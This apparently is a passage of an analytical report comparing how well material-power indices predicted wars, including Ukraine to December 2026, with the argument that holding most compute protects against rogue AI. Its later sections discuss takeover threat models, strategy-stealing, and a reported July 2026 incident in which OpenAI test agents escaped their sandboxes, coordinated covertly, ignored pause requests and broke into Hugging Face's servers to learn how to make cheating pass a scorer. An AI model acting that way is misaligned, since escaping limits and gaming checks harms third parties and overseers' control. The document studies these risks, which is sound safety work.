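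A second defence of the indices is that lists of wars leave out weak movements that were crushed early. Arreguín-Toft includes only conflicts with about 1,000 battle deaths a year, which excludes a group that the police break up in its first month. Friedman notes that British and American forces fought more than a hundred Native American tribes, but Arreguín-Toft's list has only 11 wars between the United States and Native Americans, of which the United States won nine. If the strong side had also won one unrecorded conflict for every war on his list, its share of victories would rise from 71% to 86%.

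This selection effect probably makes strong states look much less likely to beat weak opponents than they generally are. However, the recorded wars are the better guide for a government already fighting a full-scale insurgency, because its opponent has shown that it is one of the minority that are hard to crush.

Finally, many weak winners had powerful foreign backers. The Soviet Union and China supplied North Vietnam, while the United States, Pakistan and others armed the Afghan guerrillas of the 1980s. An index that compares the United States with North Vietnam leaves out a large part of the North's strength. Arreguín-Toft tested this by looking only at wars in which the weak side received no arms, supplies or advisers from abroad. When the two sides used opposite approaches, the weak side won 14 of 22 wars overall (64%), including nine of the 16 without such support (56%) and five of the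 six with it. Sponsors seem to help a good deal, but unsupported movements that fought indirectly still won more often than not.

His test probably understates what sponsors contribute, because it counts only the help they send. Fear of China kept American troops out of North Vietnam throughout the war, which protected Hanoi without Chinese infantry having to fight.

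## Forecasts of the Ukraine war and other recent wars

Researchers tested indices on the wars discussed so far when they already knew how each had ended. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 is a fairer test because officials and analysts had put their expectations on record, and figures for both countries were public.

### The balance before the invasion

Steinback and Childs put Ukraine at about 20% of Russia's CINC score and 7% of its GDP, which makes Russia's GDP about 14 times Ukraine's. Russia also had about 3.3 times Ukraine's population, so its GDP per head was a little over four times as high. Multiplying the ratios for GDP and GDP per head gives Russia an advantage of roughly 60 to 1 in net resources. The last column of the table treats each share as the probability of a Russian victory and gives the Brier penalty if Russia does not win.

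| Measure | Russia to Ukraine | Russia's share | Penalty if Russia does not win |
|---|---|---|---|
| CINC | 5 to 1 | 83% | 0.69 |
| GDP | 14 to 1 | 93% | 0.87 |
| Net resources | 60 to 1 | 98% | 0.97 |

Net resources had the best record in Beckley's wars, but it gave Russia the largest lead of any measure here because Ukraine was poorer per head. Measuring GDP at purchasing power parity would narrow the gap, but Russia would still be ahead. A forecaster who ignored the size of Russia's lead and relied only on CINC's 70% success rate in one-on-one wars would receive a penalty of 0.49.

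### What people expected in February 2022

*War and Power* (O'Brien 2025) collects the forecasts that look worst today. In closed briefings in early February 2022, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, told Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of an invasion. He expected 15,000 Ukrainian and 4,000 Russian battle deaths. Michael Kofman, a well-known analyst of the Russian military, thought Russia would take more than two-thirds of Ukraine and end the war in a few weeks. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute said that Russia could devastate Ukraine's forces in the east "within the first 30–40 minutes" and win in a few days. On 25 February, an American official offered to evacuate President Volodymyr Zelensky.

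O'Brien quotes these people to show how wrong they were, so his list is not a fair sample of opinion. None of the forecasts he quotes includes a probability. Milley's "could fall" is compatible with both a 90% and a 40% chance that Kyiv would fall. His Brier penalty would be 0.81 if he meant 90% and 0.16 if he meant 40%.

These analysts relied on more than an index. Milley considered the troops on the border, their firepower and their ability to combine different arms, which is close to what Biddle calls force employment, but his forecast was still badly wrong. The failed forecasts about Ukraine therefore don't show that adding expert judgements of military skill to the material balance improves predictions, since experts may misjudge that skill.

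O'Brien wrote in January 2022 that an invasion would strain Russia's military more than anything since the Cold War. He pointed to shortcomings Russian forces had shown from Georgia to Syria. This was a good forecast, but one success is weak evidence for a method, and people tend to remember whichever dissenter turned out to be right.

### The war up to December 2026

Russia failed to take Kyiv and had left much of northern Ukraine by 8 April 2022. That autumn Ukraine recaptured nearly all of the Kharkiv region and the city of Kherson. Steinback and Childs, writing soon afterwards, predicted that if the war stayed conventional, Russia would fail to overthrow the Ukrainian government and Ukraine would continue to liberate territory. The government has survived so far, but Russia took about 5,300 square kilometres in 2025, according to ynet's *החזית קפואה, המלחמה בוערת*. People who reject material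 indices can therefore also become overconfident after the weaker side does well for a few months.

The front hardly moved in 2026. CSIS's *Russian Blood and Treasure* estimates that Russia lost a net 400 square kilometres in April and May. *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war* (Cole, 2026) reports that Russia lost ground again in September and October, and that the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, concluded that Russian forces had lost the initiative in much of the theatre. In November Russia gained just under 20 square kilometres. An AFP analysis of ISW's data, published in Arab News' *Russian gains in Ukraine restricted in November*, puts Russia's average gain since May at about 10.5 square kilometres a month. Russia holds about 19% of Ukraine, including Crimea and the parts of the Donbas that it or its proxies controlled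 before 2022.

CSIS estimates that Russia has suffered 1.4 million casualties, including as many as 450,000 deaths. According to ynet, the think tank estimates Ukraine's casualties at 525,000–625,000, including 125,000–150,000 deaths. If Russia did lose 450,000 soldiers, at least three Russians have died for each Ukrainian. Milley had expected almost four Ukrainian deaths for each Russian one. He was forecasting a much shorter war, and all these figures are uncertain, but neither easily explains why he got the direction of the ratio wrong.

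American envoys mediated talks in Abu Dhabi in November. Cole (2026) reports in *Map shows how Ukraine war shifted* that the two sides agreed to exchange prisoners but remained deadlocked over Russia's demand that Ukraine withdraw from the Donbas. Dixon and Beznosiuk (2026) add in *The current approach to peace talks won't end Russia's war in 2027* that Russian negotiators claimed to have no mandate even to discuss halting strikes on Ukraine's energy grid. Главред's *Трамп поспішає укласти мир до січня, Путін вимагає Донбас* cites a Financial Times report that Washington expects a deal by early January 2027, though President Trump denies setting a deadline.

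Zoria (2026) reports in *Ukraine's president is ready to freeze the war where it stands* that Zelensky is ready to freeze the war at the current front line, while Russia wants about 6,000 square kilometres more. Capturing that much land would take Russia a little over a year at its 2025 pace, but 48 years at its average pace since May. The difference shows how much a projection depends on the months used to calculate the pace, and neither figure is a sensible forecast.

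Researchers cannot yet code the outcome of the war as a whole, so they have to leave it out of any success rate. If the fighting stopped at the present line, they could reasonably call it a draw, a Ukrainian success because Russia wanted to overthrow the government in Kyiv, or a Russian success because Russia would keep land it did not hold in 2021. The forecasts of victory within days or weeks have failed under any of these codings. The prediction that the side with more resources will win has not failed yet, because a capability ratio does not indicate when that side will win. For the same reason, it was of little help to governments that had to decide in February 2022 whether Ukraine would survive long enough to use their weapons.

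### Three errors

Forecasters overestimated Russia's strength, underestimated Ukraine's resolve and skill, and mostly left out foreign aid. These errors mattered at different times, which makes it easier to tell their effects apart.

Russia's army was much weaker than its size suggested. Steinback and Childs report that it was 150,000 people short of its target of nearly a million, and that about half its personnel had served for less than a year. Brigades normally kept only one battalion group, less than 30% of their strength, ready to fight. At one depot near the border, 40% of the stored equipment didn't work. The air force usually sent out one to four aircraft at a time and never won control of the sky. Capability indices leave out most of this, but analysts could have learned some of it before the war, including the share of conscripts and how few units were ready.

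Forecasters also expected little resistance. O'Brien writes that the American government saw Ukraine as corrupt and divided. Russian commanders seem to have made the same mistake, since they sent units deep into Ukraine without protecting their flanks or supplies. A badly supplied column can occupy an undefended city, but it is easy to destroy if the defenders fight. Ukraine's resistance therefore made Russia's weaknesses matter more, so no one can say how much of the failure at Kyiv each error explains.

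Foreign aid explains less of those first six weeks. Ukraine was short of advanced weapons when the invasion began, and most of the heavy equipment from its backers arrived later. Aid does much more to explain how Ukraine kept fighting for more than four years, as does Ukraine's own mobilisation, which no pre-war index could include. According to Our World in Data's *Following Russia's invasion of Ukraine, neighboring countries have increased their military spending*, Ukraine expanded its military budget tenfold.

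### Adding Ukraine's backers

An index can include Ukraine's backers by adding either their whole economies or only the aid they send. Steinback and Childs list the United States with a CINC score of 0.133 and a GDP of $20.3 trillion in 2015 prices. For Russia, the table uses a score of 0.04 and a GDP of $1.5 trillion. The only backer it adds is the United States, because including Europe would just make the result more extreme.

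| Counted on Ukraine's side | Russia's share of CINC | Russia's share of GDP | Russia's share of net resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine alone | 83% | 93% | 98% |
| Ukraine and the whole United States | 22% | 7% | 1% |

Ukraine is the clear favourite on every measure if the United States is counted on its side, but the United States did not fight and committed only a small part of its economy.

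An index that counted the aid itself, however, would still have predicted an easy Russian victory. European states had committed nearly $100 billion by early 2026, according to Inkstick's *Deep Dive Four Years of the Russian Invasion of Ukraine*, or $25 billion a year if spread evenly over four years. Adding that to Ukraine's GDP lowers Russia's share only from 93% to 92%.

This understates the value of aid, because nearly all military aid goes into the war while most of GDP does not. Suppose Russia spends 100 units a year on the war and Ukraine spends 40. Adding 40 units of aid would raise Ukraine's share of the total from 29% to 44%. Comparing war spending in this way seems the most useful approach, and it fits a stalemate far better than the GDP figures do. But in February 2022 it would have required predicting how much each government would spend and for how long. Coalition members also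 prefer to let others pay, and their policies can change with an election. LBC's *Could the war in Ukraine be over in 2027?* reports that Trump has demanded that European leaders stop arming Ukraine.

The war record that Lindley and Schildkraut compiled would have given a forecaster some reason to doubt a Russian victory. Much stronger attackers in that record usually won when no other state joined the war, but never when another state joined on the target's side. Ukraine's backers sent weapons but not armies, so its war falls somewhere between these two cases.

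### O'Brien's case against ranking powers

O'Brien blames the failed forecasts on the habit of dividing states into great powers and the rest. In 1833 the historian Leopold von Ranke defined a great power as a state that could hold out against all others combined. O'Brien argues that by that standard Europe had not had a great power for millennia. The political scientist John Mearsheimer requires only that a state be able to put up "a serious fight" against the strongest one, but he doesn't say what would count as serious. O'Brien thinks analysts called Russia a great power without a clear test and then treated the label as evidence that it would win.

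In his account, power begins with an economy that can make advanced equipment in large quantities, replace losses, and pay for both. Leaders, society and political institutions then determine what a state does with that ability, and its armed forces and alliances show how well it has used it. He therefore advises looking less at how many tanks an army has and more at what produced them.

O'Brien's account describes power better than a list of weapons does, but it is hard to test. He complains that Morgenthau's list of the components of power is so broad that he has never managed to compare two states with it. O'Brien's own factors are nearly as broad, and he says his method will not produce a single answer about who is more powerful or who would win. His view of Russia as economically weak also cannot explain why it failed against a country with a fourteenth of its GDP. To explain that, he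 has to rely on leadership, morale and the quality of the army, the factors that other analysts misjudged.

Steinback and Childs think CINC and GDP can help a government identify potential challengers, but that predicting who will win a particular war requires studying the forces involved. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, one of their examples, Russia had more than twice Japan's CINC score and 2.5 times its GDP, but Russian reinforcements had to travel for 40–50 days on a single-track railway, and Russia lost. However, they chose three wars in which the weaker side did well, so their study can't show how often an index misleads.

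### Production and manpower in a long war

Steinback and Childs also argue that modern wars usually end before economies can mobilise. Russia defeated Georgia in less than two weeks in 2008 and occupied Crimea in a little over a month in 2014. The war in Ukraine has lasted long enough for industrial production and recruitment to matter, so defenders of material indices can argue that Russia's failure to take Kyiv is evidence only about short wars.

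*Winning the Industrial War* (2025) supports part of this argument. Russia had a well-developed plan for mobilising its defence industry, carried it out early in the war and greatly increased production. Ukraine's production also rose, but by less. European members of NATO had plenty of money but struggled to expand production because they had neither a plan nor the data to make one. Weapons production clearly mattered, but GDP was a poor predictor of which countries would increase it.

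Because Ukraine has a smaller population, it could run short of soldiers before Russia does, even though CSIS estimates that Russia has suffered more than twice as many casualties. Russia's casualties amount to about 1.0% of its pre-war population, compared with 1.2–1.4% for Ukraine.

But Russia's advantage in manpower has limits. ynet puts its recruitment at 24,000–30,000 people a month, which is about its average monthly casualties since 2022 by CSIS's count. Факти ICTV's *Скільки території окупувала Росія у листопаді 2026 року* (2026) reports the Ukrainian general staff's claim that 68,104 Russians were killed or seriously wounded in November, the highest monthly figure of the war. Ukraine has an interest in high figures, but if this one is even roughly right, Russia was losing soldiers about twice as fast as it was recruiting them. More people and factories have allowed Russia to keep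 attacking for years, but they had not given it a decisive breakthrough by December 2026.

### Other recent wars

Figures published before a war imply a favourite even if nobody makes a formal forecast. In tables that Steinback and Childs published in 2023, India had 85% of the combined CINC score of India and Pakistan and about 90% of their combined GDP. The two countries fought for four days in May 2025 and then agreed to a ceasefire. No territory changed hands and both claimed success, so the conflict counts as undecided.

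Israel and Iran fought for twelve days the following month. Iran had about nine times Israel's population, a larger army and far more steel production, so it had the higher CINC score. Israel had more net resources if GDP is converted at market exchange rates, because its income per head was roughly ten times Iran's. Israel did much more damage than it suffered, which fits Beckley's view of its earlier wars. But the United States also bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and the Iranian government survived, so one could call this war undecided too. The war did not settle the conflict, since Главред reports that a war with Iran held up the talks on Ukraine for eight months in 2026.

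In September 2023, Azerbaijan took Nagorno-Karabakh from its Armenian defenders in about a day. Azerbaijan had several times Armenia's output, and Armenia's army stayed out. Of the four recent conflicts covered here, including Ukraine, this was the only one clearly decided, and the side with the higher CINC score won. CINC's success rate in decided conflicts is therefore 100%, or 50% if Israel's war counts as a victory, but the higher-ranked side clearly got what it wanted in only one of the four.

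## The argument that a larger share of compute protects against rogue AI

The case for expecting governments and companies to contain a rogue AI system rests on their material advantage, although such advantages have an uneven record in war. Legitimate actors hold nearly all the compute, meaning the hardware that trains and runs AI systems. They also have most of the money and energy, and the legal authority to seize machines or switch them off. A rogue system would start with very little. Resources can buy more resources and influence, so the side that has most of the resources today should still have most of them later.

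The argument is strongest on the practical problems a rogue system would face if it tried to grow. It might steal money fairly easily, but it would then have to buy chips or rent computing time, which is easier to prevent than the theft. The more copies of itself it ran, the more traces it would leave. Chip makers could also guard each new generation of chips more carefully than the last, so the rogue system's position might worsen over time. Some researchers doubt that anyone could eliminate every self-copying rogue system, but even they expect the world to shut such systems out of most of the chip supply.

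### Who holds the compute

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will spend $770 billion on capital investments in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the world's stock of AI compute at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 at the end of 2023, when it was already one of the leading developers. One percent of the world's stock is about 200,000, nearly twice as many, so a small share of today's compute can support a good deal of AI development.

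These figures also measure ownership rather than control. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits that compute to the cloud companies that provide it. It also assigns a significant minority of the world's chips to unspecified "Other" owners and leaves smuggled chips out of its estimates for China.

More importantly, a rogue system could be running on a lawful company's chips. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 11% of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were operating. If a developer of that size lost control of a system running on all its hardware, the remaining legitimate actors would have an advantage of about 8 to 1 rather than 99 to 1. If the same happened to all five developers that Epoch AI tracks, the advantage would be less than 2 to 1. The owners could presumably cut the power,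 but only after noticing that something was wrong.

### From 99% of resources to 99% of influence

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), has given the most careful version of the argument. It relies on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could use a corresponding strategy to gain about as much influence. He requires this influence to be flexible because people don't yet know what they want in the long run and need to be able to decide later how to use it.

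Suppose humans with aligned AI systems control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. The humans could divide into 99 groups with 1% each. By assumption, each group can do as well as the AI, so each of the 100 contestants can expect 1% of the eventual influence, and the humans can expect 99% in total. Christiano takes this step from Jessica Taylor's work on games in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount.

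The 99% is an average over possible outcomes. Humans could be certain to keep 99% of the influence, or they could have a 99% chance of keeping all of it and a 1% chance of losing all of it to the AI.

The argument requires that equal resources bring equal chances of winning, whoever holds them, but it doesn't require resources to be very decisive. In Tullock's formula, a single bloc with 99 times its rival's resources has a 99% chance of winning if m is 1, but only 91% if m is 0.5. If the bloc enters the contest as 99 separate groups, each with the same resources as the rival, then each of the 100 contestants has a 1% chance whatever the value of m, and the groups' chances add up to 99%.

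The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In a game such as gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row and an extra stone never hurts, the second player can't have a guaranteed winning strategy, because the first player could place a stone anywhere and then use that strategy. Similarly, an aligned AI could find a good plan by whatever method the unaligned one would have used, without having to watch it and copy its moves. If the plan is to start a profitable business, the aligned AI can run the same business and pay the money into a different account.

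Christiano admits he has no clean proof that the assumption holds for the world as a whole, and the formal results cover much simpler games. He thinks it is plausible enough to be a default. He adds that instead of matching a minority's strategy, a majority can stop the minority from doing something harmful.

### Aligned systems are a condition

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and he considers alignment the most important. If companies can build very capable AI systems but can't make them do what the companies intend, building one serves only the goals the system happens to end up with. The five companies' 71% of compute would then be no protection, because the systems running on it might not serve their owners.

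The 99-to-1 starting point is harder to reach than it seems. One commentator agreed that humans who had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and didn't fight among themselves would probably keep their share. But he mostly worried that people would fail to solve alignment and deploy AI systems anyway, in which case he expected unaligned AI to end up with most of the resources. The 99-to-1 case could still arise if developers mostly knew how to align their systems and somebody released an unaligned one by accident or out of malice.

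### Strategies without a useful counterpart

Most of Christiano's other exceptions involve strategies that work for only one side. An AI that doesn't care about people can threaten to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems people depend on. Humans can't make the same threat, though they could threaten the power supplies and factories that machines need. An AI that doesn't mind if the world is destroyed can also take risks that cautious actors must avoid.

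Threats could make influence independent of resources. In Christiano's example, 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another, and the 1% threaten to destroy the world unless they get an even split. If the majority believes them and gives in, a group with 1% of the resources gets half the influence. The majority can't copy this strategy, because it has far more to lose. Christiano has no firm view on how serious this problem is.

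Several critics press the point about destruction harder than Christiano does. One compares the assumption to a gunfighter who decides to copy his opponent's strategy of shooting first but is killed before he can use it. Christiano's defenders answer that the larger side needs only to have had an equally good strategy from the beginning, such as destroying the rogue system first.

This answer is correct about the logic of the assumption, but it requires the larger side to know that it has an opponent. A small rogue system's most obvious early strategy is to hide, which the people who run most of the world's economy can't do. The same critic guesses, without giving a calculation, that a group that wanted to destroy humanity with present technology would have a high chance of success with 0.25% of the world's resources. If a small share is enough for a successful first strike, the larger side's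 99% share no longer implies 99% of the influence.

Christiano is less worried about recklessness, because causing human extinction on purpose seems much easier than causing it by accident. Indifference to risk is therefore a smaller advantage than it sounds. This reasoning doesn't apply to a system that wants people gone, and he concedes in the same discussion that anyone who prefers a lifeless universe has an advantage.

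Manipulation is another one-sided strategy. If an aligned AI's goal is to do what a certain person wants, an opponent can redirect the AI by changing that person's mind. People could protect themselves by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions, but many would find this too restrictive. Some ideas may also spread more easily than others, which would favour whoever holds them.

### What legitimate actors would actually commit

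Even without any special strategy, an AI may devote a larger share of its resources to the contest than humans do. In Christiano's example, an AI with 1 unit of resources out of 100 devotes all of it to long-run influence, while humans devote a tenth of their 99. The humans then commit 9.9 units, and the AI's share of the total committed is about 9% rather than 1%. Beckley made a similar correction when he tried to count only the resources states have left after meeting their own needs. Most of the world's AI compute is likewise used for other work, such as answering customers' questions and choosing which advertisements to show.

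Christiano replies that this gives the AI a one-time advantage, after which the contest continues as before. He adds that the majority could take back some of that advantage by taxing those who save. One critic objects that a single loss of this kind could still deprive humanity of much of the universe's potential value.

Christiano also considers whether AI systems with explicit goals might find it easier than humans to agree on a compromise and act together. Humans quarrel over how to govern anything they own jointly, but he thinks existing ways of cooperating are good enough to keep this problem small.

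The free-riding model from the world wars suggests that free-riding could matter more here, since everybody would benefit from containing a rogue system, whoever did the work. With 99 equally strong partners against one equally strong opponent, and m at 1, the partners together make about 10 times the opponent's effort, not 99 times. Their chance of winning is 91%, compared with 99% if each partner counted the benefit to all the others. In this simple model, free-riding therefore raises the rogue system's chance from 1% to 9%. A government that could tax companies and compel them to cooperate would remove much of the problem within its own borders.

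### Systems that have to ask first

Another objection is that human values are harder to serve than a fixed goal. A rogue system can plan decades ahead for whatever it wants, but an aligned one has to respect what its users want now. Those users may not realise that a reputation, a strategic location or a technology with a long lead time will matter later.

Christiano answers that a good assistant would interpret its instructions more broadly. It could get its users into a strong position and later ask them what they want to do with it. If the users expect other agents' resources to prove more useful than their own, the assistant should gather those instead. The critic replies that a chess player facing a far stronger opponent may know that the opponent is getting the better position, but can do nothing about it except hand every move to a computer.

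The critic seems right that human control is a disadvantage, because a rogue system can make decisions without waiting for a person to understand them. Christiano's answer works if people can trust their systems to gather power for them even when they can't follow every step. That is a demanding standard of alignment.

People might also give resources to an unaligned system. In the discussion, Christiano says he is particularly worried that they will do this because it seems like a good idea at the time, and he says it probably belongs on his list. Moving 1% of the world's resources from the legitimate side to the rogue one would cut a 99-to-1 advantage to 49 to 1. Security measures against theft would not prevent such a transfer.

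Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to act on while studying how it could fail. Some readers thought his list of possible failures showed that it was mostly false. Part of the disagreement is about what the assumption is for. Christiano uses it partly as a target for research, since developers could try to build AI systems that leave people able to match any strategy a rogue system might use. The exceptions are then problems for researchers to work on, but they are also reasons to doubt that the current distribution of compute makes people safe.

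### When growth rates differ

Each side's share of resources stays constant only if both sides grow at the same rate. Suppose legitimate actors start with 99% of resources and double what they have every year. The table shows the rogue system's share.

| Years | Rogue system doubles yearly | Triples yearly | Grows tenfold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 1% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.2% | 20% |
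| 3 | 1% | 3.3% | 56% |
| 5 | 1% | 7.1% | 97% |
| 10 | 1% | 37% | over 99.9% |

The number of years until the two sides are equal is the logarithm of the starting ratio divided by the logarithm of the ratio between their yearly growth factors. If the larger side starts with 99 times as much compute and doubles it every year, a system that triples its compute every year catches up in ln 99 ÷ ln 1.5, or about 11 years. One that grows tenfold every year catches up in ln 99 ÷ ln 5, or just under 3 years. At tenfold growth, starting with a hundredth of that system's initial compute adds less than 3 years, so the starting share matters far less than the growth rate.

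Lawful companies' computing power has recently grown faster than the world's total. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, while the global stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if the two biggest users started with a combined 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years. It offers this as a naive illustration, because companies that big would soon be unable to grow faster than chip production.

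A rogue system would run into the same limit, probably much earlier. If it started with 200,000 H100-equivalents and grew tenfold in a year, it would have 2 million, more than Epoch AI's central estimate for any developer at the end of 2025. OpenAI got its chips by signing contracts and raising money in public. A system in hiding probably could not acquire more chips than OpenAI unnoticed, unless it took over machines that already had owners. But it could also gain influence through better software, stolen money or human helpers, which a count of chips would not measure.

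Accelerating growth might even favour the larger side. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what happens if AI accelerates growth, with output creating more labour and labour creating more output. Most economists don't expect a large acceleration. If it happened and each side depended only on its own output, the bigger economy would grow faster and its lead would widen. Forethought uses the curve Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a side's starting output and k sets the pace. With starting outputs of 99 and 1, the smaller side grows by about 1% in the time the larger takes to grow tenfold, and its share of total output falls from 1% to 0.1%.

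Forethought doubts this argument mainly because those who are behind can copy the leader's technology. It thinks preventing this might be extremely hard, because spies, hackers and ordinary customers all spread knowledge. Copying should help a rogue AI even more than it helps a country, since the AI is a product of the leaders' technology.

A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that even a small nation could easily outgrow everyone else if it had a head start of years, or perhaps only months, while AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. The rest of the world would also have to not attack it or impose a very strict trade embargo. If the same holds for a rogue system, having a large majority of resources protects people only if they use those resources in time.

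### Keeping chips away from rogue actors

Controlling who gets chips is one way to use the advantage early. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the recipient, and owners would report every resale or relocation. Inspectors would check the chips' locations against these records, helped by tamper-evident cameras in data centres. The chips could also use signal delays to detect which country they were in, and stop working if they left it or failed to renew their authorisation. They could be set to connect only to chips on an approved list, which would make it harder to assemble a large cluster in secret.

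Proponents of this argument cite a correlation of over 95% between an AI model's performance on standard tests and the compute used to train it. This is a good reason to expect a rogue actor without chips to struggle to build the most capable systems. It is weaker evidence that a shortage of chips would constrain a rogue system that already exists, because running a trained model takes far less compute than training it.

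Price alone would not keep a rogue system below 1% of the world's compute. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, when it had an average of about a million H100-equivalents. At that rate, 200,000 would cost roughly $3 billion a year. Hendrycks and colleagues note that North Korea has stolen billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, and expect a sufficiently advanced AI could do the same or better. To keep the system below 1%, sellers would have to refuse to deal with it, which licensing is meant to ensure.

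Hendrycks and colleagues want legitimate actors to keep control of the chips, but they don't believe a larger share would be enough to contain a rogue system once it was loose. They think attackers have the advantage in biological weapons and in cyberattacks on infrastructure. A pathogen can spread before anyone develops a cure, and many power and water systems run software that nobody has updated for years. In their simplest scenario, an AI takes over robots, uses them to release biological weapons, and rebuilds infrastructure under its own control after people can no longer resist. They conclude that a single powerful rogue system might be impossible to bring back under control.

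Hendrycks and colleagues also regard large data centres as easy targets. Builders can't currently protect those above ground from hypersonic missiles, and building them underground would take three to five times as long. Hackers could damage cooling systems or quietly corrupt a model during training. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss these weaknesses because they expect rival states to exploit them against each other. A rogue system capable of the same attacks could reduce its opponents' share of compute without acquiring any chips.

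## What carries over from wars to a contest with rogue AI

Nobody has yet fought a rogue AI system that was trying to take power, so the compute argument can't be tested against past cases. Wars are the nearest substitute, but both sides in every war were human and about equally intelligent, so any lesson about AI is an inference. The indices themselves don't help, because a rogue system has no people, cities, steelworks or soldiers, and its CINC score would be close to zero however dangerous it was. The reasons why resources did or didn't bring victory may carry over better than the scores.

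One event allows a partial check. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI ran its models as agents, which work through a task on a computer without step-by-step instructions, to measure how well they could exploit flaws in software. The test environments were supposed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, later examined what happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched found a way to communicate. These agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700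 joined the attack.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could make cheating look legitimate. They were not trying to take over the world. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its version of the test did not include the check they hoped to fool, so the effort did not improve their scores. The agents were only partly rogue, because they acted outside OpenAI's control but still wanted a good result on OpenAI's test.

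The dates below come mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent use an improvised message board and notices forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to one of the tests, and they advise that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity causes an outage; OpenAI revokes their access and then resumes testing |
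| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and get back onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems, until Hugging Face cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems prompts a new investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and begins to contain them |
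| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of models mainly responsible |

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the alert that led OpenAI to them came eight days later. Hugging Face, a much smaller company, cut them off after about two days. By then the agents had run commands on 41 of its servers, and they had gone from the first server to administrator-level control in several parts of its network in less than 13 hours.

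The agents worked mainly on OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agents pooled computing power across tests that should have been separate. A count of chips by owner would have credited that computing power to the legitimate side even while the agents were using it.

### Resources held and resources used

Beckley's distinction between gross and net resources seems to carry over well, since compute committed to customers is not available for defence. OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it didn't run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI improved the monitors with hindsight, but it suggests that OpenAI had enough compute to catch its agents and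 was using it for other things.

Defenders could probably shift resources into the contest faster than states at war could. The United States needed three years to raise its military spending from 2% to 42% of national income, because it had to build factories and train soldiers. A company can presumably move chips from one job to another within days. The gap between gross and net resources should therefore matter most before the defenders know they have an opponent.

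Defenders may not be able to use all the compute they want to. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. The providers' safety filters blocked its requests because the logs were full of attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish a victim's requests from an attacker's. The company then switched to an openly available model on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. A count of the defenders' resources would have included the commercial models, even though the company couldn't use them for this work.

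Free-riding weakened wartime coalitions, and it may be a bigger problem in a contest with rogue AI. A coalition member suffers if its side loses, but when a company neglects monitoring, most of the damage can fall on others. In July, for example, the agents belonged to OpenAI and many of the compromised servers belonged to Hugging Face. Suppose monitoring costs a company 10 and prevents expected damage of 4 to itself and 20 to everyone else. The monitoring is worth 24 in total, but the company loses 6 by paying for it.

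Governments can change these incentives. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it kept testing advanced models despite knowing its safeguards were inadequate, according to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*. OpenAI rejects the allegations. If such suits succeed, developers will bear more of the cost of neglecting security.

A rogue system's copies may have less trouble cooperating. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results would help the group. However, other agents had pressed them to do it, choosing ones that had little budget left or believed they had already spoiled their chances, which makes this weaker evidence of selflessness. OpenAI also describes agents that got in each other's way, ignored requests to pause or refused to take part because they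 thought the attack was wrong. The agents cooperated better than their designers intended, but far from perfectly.

### Unequal aims and the choice of moment

Mack argued that weak countries can outlast great powers because they have more at stake. Something similar could happen with AI if a rogue system needs only to persist, while the defenders have to keep banks, hospitals and power grids running on the networks it is hiding in. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers (IBTimes UK, *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*). This is a forecast, and the July agents came nowhere near it. But switching off every infected machine would be very expensive if much of the world economy depended on them.

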